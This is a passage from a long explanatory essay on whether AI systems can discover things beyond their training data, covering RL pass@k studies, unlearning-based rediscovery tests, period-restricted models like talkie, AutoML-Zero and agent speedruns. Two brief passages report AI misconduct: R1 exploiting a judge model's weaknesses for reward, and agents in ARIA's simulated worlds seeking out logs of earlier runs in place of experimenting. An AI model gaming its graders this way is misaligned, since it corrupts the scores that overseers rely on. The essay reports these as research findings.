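| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share the model could solve within 256 tries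 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 256 tries 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one attempt used valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

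By contrast, a model distilled from R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many tries each was given. This suggests that a model can gain new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher.

Andrew Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, also co-wrote this paper. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) later applied the same test to Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few tries and the base models did better with many, but the base models' advantage was not statistically significant.

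### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. Their models outperformed the base model across many values of *k*, and solved some problems that the base model failed however many tries it had. The improvement depended strongly on how well the base model could already do a task and on how long training lasted.

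NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL, the company's earlier method of training for longer, had shrinking gains after thousands of steps, and its performance stagnated or began to decline. The next method, BroRL, samples more attempts instead of only adding steps.

A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, as in the example where all 16 attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. It proposes a curriculum, in which success on some problems prepares the model for others. A person or a program has to find problems of suitable difficulty.

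*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million, and even with 256 tries its chance of success is 0.15 per cent. If training on simpler problems raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

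This argument removes much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues note that random typing would eventually produce any correct solution, so "within the base model's ability" has to mean within a realistic number of tries. On long tasks, the base model can succeed too rarely for anyone to find its correct solutions. Its hidden ability is also of little use to people who have no way to recognise the right answer among 256.

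The evidence also comes mainly from fairly small open models. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. AI has since solved mathematics problems whose solutions were not in any training text, so it is implausible that existing human knowledge is a strict ceiling. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show how much of this ability came from pretraining and how much from trial and error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make.

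### Why the same training works better on some models

The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model, as they should if it builds on what pretraining supplied. Absolute Zero raised the overall score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points, against about 10 for the Qwen coding model of similar size. Among the Qwen coding models, Zhao and colleagues found gains of 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter coding model started worse at mathematics than the general Qwen model of the same size but ended slightly better. Its extra pretraining on code seems to have made self-play more productive.

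In another 2025 experiment, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning training to 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, using a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30. Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon unpromising approaches before the training, while Llama lacked these habits, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen them. When the researchers first trained Llama on a small number of examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers.

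The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were accurate. The same treatment did little for Llama models. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something that Qwen had already learned. A large gain on one model is therefore poor evidence of new ability, though accurate rewards may sometimes do more than bring out what a model has already learned.

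These results suggest that a company trying to automate AI research would find it hard to replace human text with trial and error, or the reverse. Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective, and a model with no useful habits in a field may get almost nothing from practising there.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton call for a shift towards learning by trial and error. They argue that a system that imitates people can match human ability in many fields but can't go far beyond it, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Human data also contains people's mistakes. They suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics.

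One proposal is to build agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from measured results. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might learn from tests of their strength. Such agents could also develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

The historical example supports their case less than it first appears to. People got from spirits to Newton while inheriting the old ideas, because they could test those ideas against what they saw. Human text may therefore limit a system that only imitates it without permanently limiting one that can run tests. R1-Zero is a system of the second kind, since it began with human text and then improved by finding out which of its own answers were right.

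Zhao and colleagues end their paper by welcoming the era of experience. Their own model's experience was limited to running short programs, but they suggest the web, simulations of the world and scientific experiments as later sources of feedback. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

A trustworthy score can be hard to find. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but say that writing and many other tasks have no reliable verifier. When DeepSeek used another model to judge such tasks, longer training led R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used the judge's rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, and otherwise relied on human-written or human-checked examples.

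### Paying experts to write the tests

AI companies have responded by paying people to build training environments for tasks that had no existing score. Each environment contains a task, the files and software needed to do it, and a way to grade the result. An accountant might supply company records with errors in them, along with a list of what a good audit should find. If no program can grade the work, the expert writes a rubric that assigns points to each criterion, and a language model applies it.

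OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025 to test models rather than train them, illustrates the labour involved. The company had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A single criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance.

The available figures cover only parts of this industry. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The next month Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers for such work, said it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, though that includes other kinds of data work. Both figures are consistent with Transformer's estimate of billions of dollars a year for all outside data.

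The accountant's environment is a new form of human knowledge. It records which mistakes matter and what competent work looks like, which she learned from her training and colleagues. It can support more learning than a worked solution, because a model that copies one audit gets only one example, while a model that practises on the same task can make thousands of attempts and may find a faster method than hers. She only has to recognise good work, which is often easier than producing it.

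Her rubric also limits the model in the way Silver and Sutton say human ratings do. If she doesn't know that a pattern in the records indicates fraud, she will give no points for noticing it. An environment based on real outcomes, such as whether investigators later confirmed the fraud, would avoid this problem but might take years to return a score.

Expert-written environments are therefore closer to a bottleneck in medicine or law than in programming, where automatic tests are easy to create. Models may eventually write the environments themselves, though the agents tested in AutoDataBench were still poor at a similar task.

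AI research needs fewer of these experts than the spending suggests, because an AI can practise speeding up code or training small models without anyone writing a rubric. Choosing which idea should get a month of a company's computing power is much harder to practise, because each attempt is expensive and the company seldom finds out what the rejected ideas would have achieved.

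## Models tested on discoveries they were never shown

Experiments on trial and error can't rule out that the key ideas were already in a model's pretraining text. A rediscovery test addresses this by withholding a known result from a model and checking whether the model can work it out. Researchers can either train a finished model further until it stops recalling the result, which they call unlearning, or train a new model entirely on text written before anyone knew the result. Unlearning allows tests of more capable models but may leave parts of the answer behind. Old text is less likely to contain parts of the answer, but so little of it survives that the resulting models are weak.

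### Making a model forget an algorithm

Most research on unlearning aims to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from models. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test whether a model can make discoveries. Yang would remove a known result along with its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of reasoning from which a model could piece it together. The model would then get only basic axioms and tools, and a proof verifier or a hidden set of tests would check whether it had derived the result again. It is hard to decide how much to remove, because removing everything that leads to a theorem could also remove what its discoverer knew. A model's failure would then be weak evidence that it cannot make discoveries.

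A team based mainly at Tsinghua University turned the proposal into an experiment. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, who are not the group behind Absolute Zero, chose 20 classic algorithms and three open models. Two were 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, one of which (Thinking) reasons at length before it answers. The third was Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. For each algorithm, they made each model forget in two stages:

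1. They asked the original model about the algorithm under a random made-up name, to get answers along the lines of "I don't know". They put the real name back into about 3,000 of these exchanges and trained the model to imitate them.
2. They then used reinforcement learning. The model answered questions about the algorithm, and another model judged the answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise.

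The model then had to solve a programming problem within a time limit that, as far as the researchers could tell, only the missing algorithm or an equivalent could meet. It had 128 attempts at each of three hint levels, and up to 20 rounds per attempt to run code and revise it. After each failed submission, the same model acted as a critic and explained what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of the 20 algorithms that each model got right at least once.

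| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 55% | 70% | 100% |

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded even once without a hint. The step-by-step hints describe the whole algorithm in words, so the high scores in the last column show only that the models could still program.

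Difficulty accounts for most of the pattern. A Chinese programming site rates problems based on 18 of the algorithms. The models recovered 11 of the 12 with low ratings and none of the six with higher ones. The low-rated exception was a method for finding the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate whenever the counter reaches zero. This takes only a few lines of code, but it is hard to think of. Gemma proposed a different method that checked 64 items chosen from across the list. It passed the automatic tests, but the researchers rejected it because the choices followed a fixed sequence, so it would fail on some lists.

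Starting over helped more than continuing an attempt. Feedback from its own criticism raised the reasoning Qwen model's average success rate from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent, but the model recovered no additional algorithms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the approach a model takes at the start of an attempt, because later rounds mostly refine it.

### Dijkstra's algorithm and Strassen's

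Edsger Dijkstra said he worked out his algorithm in about twenty minutes at a café in 1956. The algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting place to all others. At each step, it picks the unvisited place with the shortest known distance from the start, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that place shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

After unlearning, the reasoning Qwen model recovered the algorithm without hints in 56 per cent of attempts and Gemma in 88 per cent. In one transcript, Qwen first gave up and submitted code that treated every road as equally long. It then tried Bellman–Ford, an older, slower method. In the fourth round it worked out that scanning all the unprocessed places for the nearest one would be fast enough, and its program passed. In another attempt, the model considered the same idea but rejected it as part of Prim's algorithm,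 a similar method for a different problem. In the twentieth round it submitted Bellman–Ford again and suggested that the time limit must be a mistake.

The successes are weaker evidence of invention than they look. The question asked for a method of a certain speed, and in the successful transcript the model worked backwards from that speed. The Livermore physicists had a similar advantage, since they knew that a bomb could be built. The model also remembered several related algorithms. Unlearning worked least well on Dijkstra's algorithm. Across the three models, only 72 to 82 per cent of test answers about it showed no knowledge of it, compared with an average of 90 to 96 per cent for all the algorithms.

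Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method divides each grid into four blocks and needs eight multiplications of blocks. Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums and differences of blocks, such as

(*A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂) × (*B*₁₁ + *B*₂₂),

and then adding and subtracting the seven results. The saving compounds because the algorithm multiplies the blocks in the same way. A grid with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, so the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

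None of the models found Strassen's method after unlearning, even with a hint to use fewer than eight multiplications. When the hint listed all seven multiplications, Gemma succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, the reasoning Qwen model in 25 per cent and the other Qwen model in none. Without hints, Gemma's success rate fell from 61 per cent before unlearning to zero afterwards. Neither Qwen model had solved the problem without hints even before unlearning, so their later failures are not evidence that they forgot the method.

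The two algorithms differ in how much a partial solution helps. A slow route-finding program gives correct answers, and its author can see where it wastes time. A version of Strassen's algorithm with six of the seven products right gives wrong answers, with little indication of how close it is to being correct.

### What the models still knew, and what they had learned to avoid

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much milder intervention that left the models' parameters unchanged. They stopped four models from writing the names of algorithms by blocking the tokens that begin those names. The models misspelled the names instead, so the researchers blocked the misspellings too. For Dijkstra's algorithm and the reasoning Qwen model, the list of blocked tokens grew to 42.

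Blocking the names lowered the average success rate by 23 percentage points. The two smaller models' success rates on an algorithm for splitting a network at its weakest point fell from 70 and 93 per cent to zero. These models seem to have relied on the name to recall the method. Some of the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary words, but scores on general tests of programming and mathematics fell by only about 4 and 6 points, so clumsier writing can't explain most of the drop.

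The larger models depended less on names. Success rates fell by 28 and 39 per cent of their original value in the models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and by 19 and 21 per cent in those with 27 and 31 billion. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to assume the largest commercial models would do as badly as the smallest ones here.

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take a related approach in *AInstein*, disguising the question instead of restricting the answer. They present landmark ideas as puzzles without their technical vocabulary. Neither approach removes knowledge from the model, so a correct answer may still come from memory.

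Unlearning may not remove it either. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, trained an open model to forget claims from computer-science papers. Its score on the original questions fell from 94 to 58 per cent, but its score on reworded questions about the same claims fell only from 89 to 88. Harsher training of another model on medical claims lowered both scores sharply, but also cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 65 to 47 per cent. Zhao and colleagues used different unlearning methods but faced the same trade-off between removing specific knowledge and preserving the model's general knowledge.

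Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because any leftover knowledge would only help. That holds only if unlearning doesn't make models worse at inventing, and there are two reasons to doubt it:

- Some copies lost general ability. Gemma scored 82 per cent on a mathematics contest before unlearning, but 46 per cent after forgetting one of the algorithms that it then failed to recover.
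- The judge penalised any correct description of the algorithm's central idea, even one "presented as a fresh derivation". The training may therefore have taught models to avoid the idea as well as to forget it.

The researchers reduced the second risk by leaving programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and the models did use the idea when a hint supplied it. But a model that uses an idea from a hint might still avoid proposing it on its own.

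The experiment is good evidence that small models often solve textbook problems by recalling solutions they have seen. It is much weaker evidence for the team's broader conclusion that current AI has limited ability to invent important algorithms, because the unlearning tests included no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

### A model that stops at the end of 1930

Training on old text avoids the problem of forgetting, because the model never learns the answer. When it appeared in April 2026, talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, was the largest model of this kind. According to the developers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, points out that American copyright has expired on everything published before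 that year.

The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It comes to 20 tokens per parameter, which is the compute-optimal ratio but less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. To train talkie for conversation, the developers used questions and answers from old reference works, because modern chat transcripts would have brought in modern knowledge.

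Levine and his colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events after 1930, and were interested in whether it could anticipate later inventions and scientific results. They also showed it a few short programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. Programming is a cleaner test than history because a misdated newspaper from the 1930s could add later events to the training text, but it would not contain Python. The model wrote only very simple programs, but it could not have copied them from its training text.

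### How later facts get in

Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1930 is much cheaper than training a new one. But according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it doesn't reliably suppress what the model knows about later years, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question. A model might avoid mentioning the Second World War and still judge the politics of 1930 by what came after.

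Models trained only on old text can also pick up later facts, a problem known as temporal leakage. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Archives misdate some documents, and a reprint of an old book may have a new preface. AI systems that read scanned pages can also insert modern facts where the print is unclear, so talkie's developers used older text-recognition software, although it makes more ordinary mistakes.

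*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, used a language model to sort books by date, and its builders checked the results themselves. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. The description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* discloses that the standard version included some later material, so he had to make a cleaner one.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with 2,344 dated historical events. One test measures how well the model predicts a description of each event. The descriptions became harder to predict around the model's cut-off date and stayed harder afterwards, as expected if little had leaked. The other test uses questions about the events, and a correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak. But a model that can't recall events from before its cut-off will also fail on later ones,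 even if they were in its training data, so a weak model can appear to have less leakage than it does.

A few stray pages in the training data matter more when a model is tested on a famous discovery than when it is asked about ordinary history. They might not affect the history question, because the model would need to have been trained on the right page. But a single misdated encyclopedia entry on relativity contains the discovery that the test is supposed to withhold.

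### From 1911 to general relativity

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way to test for general intelligence. Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that covers other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI could ask for experiments, and people would respond according to what was possible in that period, much as the committee supplied measurements to the Livermore bomb designers. This is fairer than simpler tests, in which a model must work out by reasoning alone what scientists discovered partly through observation. It also creates a new way for later knowledge to leak to the model, because the people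 who respond know which experiments turned out to matter.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail such tests. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation, often from very few observations. Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have found general relativity by induction, because he had little data that contradicted Newton. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with those assumptions. To do that, he suggests, models would need a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

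The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model to predict orbits in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but not the law, and behaved as if each solar system had its own, incorrect law of gravity. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI system can propose a law, test it and try again.

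Hla, whose models have about 3.3 billion parameters, came closest to running the test itself. He gave one of them, trained on text from before 1900, a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. It failed most of the time, and seemed to imitate the way physicists wrote without following the physics.

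The lift thought experiment already contains the leap that Zahavy thinks language models can't make, so this model only had to deduce what follows from it, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could do. It failed, probably because of its size.

Hla could recognise the remark about pulses as promising because he knew what Einstein had concluded. A physicist in 1900 who read all the model's answers could not have told it from the wrong ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect good and bad ideas to be mixed in this way. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result. If 30 out of 100 observations are of things that turned up only once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is about 30 per cent. The paper applies the estimate to facts in training text and concludes that a model's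 discoveries can't be fully separated from its false statements, since both come from outside what it has read. A fair test should therefore count the bad ideas as well as the good one, or make the model choose which idea to defend.

### What a pass or a failure would prove

By 1911 physicists had most of what they needed for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 19th century and had developed tools for calculating with it by 1900. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction that gravity bends light. The training text of a model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore already include his idea about gravity and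 acceleration.

Passing would still be remarkable. The model would have to realise that the geometry was relevant, which Einstein learned from his friend Marcel Grossmann in 1912, and then find the correct equations, which took Einstein three more years. But it would only be completing an approach that Einstein had already chosen. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at the equations at almost the same time, after hearing Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory.

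An earlier cut-off makes the test harder but doesn't remove the problem. The training data for Hla's *GPT-1905* covers Max Planck's early work on energy quanta and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity. Lorentz had already published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, though he interpreted them differently. Einstein's contribution was largely an explanation of why they hold.

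Passing this test would show that an AI can reach the next discovery from the knowledge of one period without human help. It would not show that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge, since the model would depend on everything people had written up to its cut-off. For AI that improves AI, the ability to make the next discovery is more relevant, because such a system already has the knowledge of its own time. But rediscovering one famous result would not show how often the model could make such discoveries, and the model could also produce that result if later text had leaked into its training data.

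A failure by today's dated models proves very little. If a model of the same size trained on modern text couldn't explain general relativity either, the dated model's failure would show only that both are too small. Scaling up would help, and talkie's developers planned a model comparable to GPT-3 as their next step. But the supply of old text is fixed, so developers may be unable to build a model that is both as capable as today's best and ignorant of relativity.

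### Newer discoveries and invented worlds

Every commercial model has its own cut-off date, so researchers can also test it on findings published afterwards. This lets them use the strongest models. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research questions from 30 papers, and all the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after their cut-offs. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) found a similar weakness with new findings in biology.

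*InquiTree* concludes that current models can't yet drive scientific discovery by themselves, but the drop in their scores on new papers doesn't establish that. Models have an advantage on papers they have read, so their scores would drop on new ones even if they were excellent at reasoning about unfamiliar work. The size of the drop partly measures how much memory inflated their scores on the familiar papers.

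A related test asks models to predict what scientists will find. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used questions about discoveries made after each model's cut-off, and a second AI checked whether any answer mentioned something the model should not have known about. It found that frontier models' skill at scientific reasoning did not reliably carry over to forecasting. But many experimental results are hard for anyone to predict, so a model that forecasts poorly may still be good at making discoveries if it can run tests.

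Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) placed agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules, which they had to work out by experiment. The agents could not have learned the rules from historical texts, but in early runs some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them.

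## AI systems reinventing machine-learning methods

An AI that improves AI needs to find better ways to train models and run research. Some systems that search for such methods began with no knowledge of machine learning. Others use language models that have read much of the field's literature, so a good method they produce may be one they remember, a new combination of known ideas, or a real discovery.

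### Gradient descent from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved computer programs that could learn. Each program had one part that prepared its memory, one that made a prediction about a single example, and one that changed the memory after the program received the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. The operations did not include derivatives, which show how the error changes when a parameter changes.

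The search began with empty programs. In each cycle, the software picked about ten programs at random, copied the most accurate one, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program. It tested programs on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. The main experiments ran on 10,000 processors at once. In a competition entry, Real and colleagues reported that a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

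Trying programs at random would have been hopeless, because as few as one in a trillion may learn even a trivial task. In a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) report that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster, since it can build on programs only slightly better than the rest.

An evolutionary search found gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It also found several refinements that researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to the inputs. The best evolved program classified 84.1 per cent of full-size images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for a simple neural network designed by people.

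In an easier search, evolution also rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. Real and colleagues made this search easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs, fixing the number of instructions in each part of the algorithm, and generating the training data with networks of the same kind.

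Even in the broader search, people had decided that each program would handle one example at a time, making a prediction, seeing the answer and then learning from it. That ruled out techniques that need several examples at once. People also had to read the evolved code to find which numbers needed retuning for larger images.

AutoML-Zero wasn't trained on text, so it couldn't have recalled gradient descent. This makes it clearer evidence of rediscovery than the unlearning tests on classic algorithms. Knowledge of machine learning was an accelerant here, because a search could do without it given a trillion attempts and a quick, reliable score.

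The runs showed little sign of anything new, and Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". When the task had ten kinds of object, 24 of 30 runs calculated the size of their learning steps from the average of the program's parameters, and the researchers didn't know why this helped.

### A learning rule with its own concepts

A Google DeepMind team went further with DiscoRL, introduced in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025). Most human-designed rules for updating a program in reinforcement learning have it predict its future reward and learn from its mistakes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had called it an open question whether an automated search could find an alternative to such basic concepts.

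DiscoRL searches for a rule in three steps:

1. Many game-playing programs practise in different games. Besides choosing actions, each program outputs extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. A separate neural network, which serves as the learning rule, looks at what happened and sets targets for both the actions and the extra numbers.
3. The software adjusts this network so that programs trained with it earn more reward.

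The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on 57 Atari games. According to davidlxu's *Paper Notes* (2026), its average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on games not used in the search, and a search across more varied games produced a stronger rule.

Oh and colleagues found that some of the extra numbers had come to carry information about large upcoming rewards, and others about how uncertain the program's later choices would be. This is the best evidence in this section of a new idea about learning, although the idea is stored in a network's parameters, which are harder to study than a formula. People still designed the games and the method for adjusting the rule. The new rule produced better game players but not a better way of searching for rules.

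### Repeating other people's speed-ups

Language models start with far more knowledge than these searches, and a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun can test how well they use it. Contestants try to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Muon, a method for updating parameters that was invented during the contest, later proved useful for much larger models.

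Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. They measured the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record).

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would have recovered half.

Some agents received hints about what people had changed, written as pseudocode (an outline of the program), ordinary prose, or a short imitation of a research paper. The table gives the average share recovered over 19 records. The ranges cover five ways of organising an agent's attempts.

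| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

The models may have seen some of these records in training, which could have inflated their scores. They still recovered less than half of the speed-up, even with a full description of it. Their main difficulty was therefore turning a known idea into working code, which more written knowledge of the same kind would not have solved.

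Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the models were given instructions for a software tool that one record depended on, and that may have been released after their training data ended. The instructions slightly lowered their scores. In the second, o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, as a self-improving system would have to. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third.

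Those models are now far behind the best. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that most published tests of research agents used older models. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the top score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026.

Newer models have also done well on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the method for updating parameters), its schedule, the starting values and some settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes leaving two agents to work on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

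The agents had some human help. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, Bakouch (2026) recalled that the team stopped and restarted the agents several times. Shortly before publication, the agents no longer held the record, so the team drew on recent human records for the last round. The final result probably combined people's ideas with the agents' own, much as each human record builds on earlier ones.

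Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models in 153 runs. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent. Fable 5 ran for almost nine days and was at 3,010 steps after the first, so more than half of its improvement came later. This shows that an agent can now keep improving a training method for days. The percentages aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because the starting points and rules differ.

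### Matching known results and beating them

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found both known results and results better than any previously published. A language model could have remembered the known results but not the better ones. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

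DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. The matches may not be independent rediscoveries, because the language models' training data probably covered many of the problems. The improvements were new, though they may have combined familiar techniques. One was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice (7 × 7 = 49).

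AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. It made an important calculation in that training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. This saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent. METR (2026) adds that such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that reports tend to favour successes.

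### Changing the settings or changing how a model learns

Faster calculation does not change how a model learns. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that better learning methods matter more for self-improvement, because hardware limits the gains from faster calculation, while every later training run can reuse a better method. They tested whether agents look for better learning methods.

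Each agent received ten research projects and had four hours on one GPU to improve each project's training algorithm. Chi and colleagues then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent could not run. They put all results on one scale, where 0 is a useless model, 0.1 is the original algorithm's performance and 1 is a perfect result.

The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm. But the scale is harsh; on one task, for example, a perfect score would require predicting every token of a text with certainty, which no model can do. The low scores therefore don't show that agents missed most of the possible improvement.

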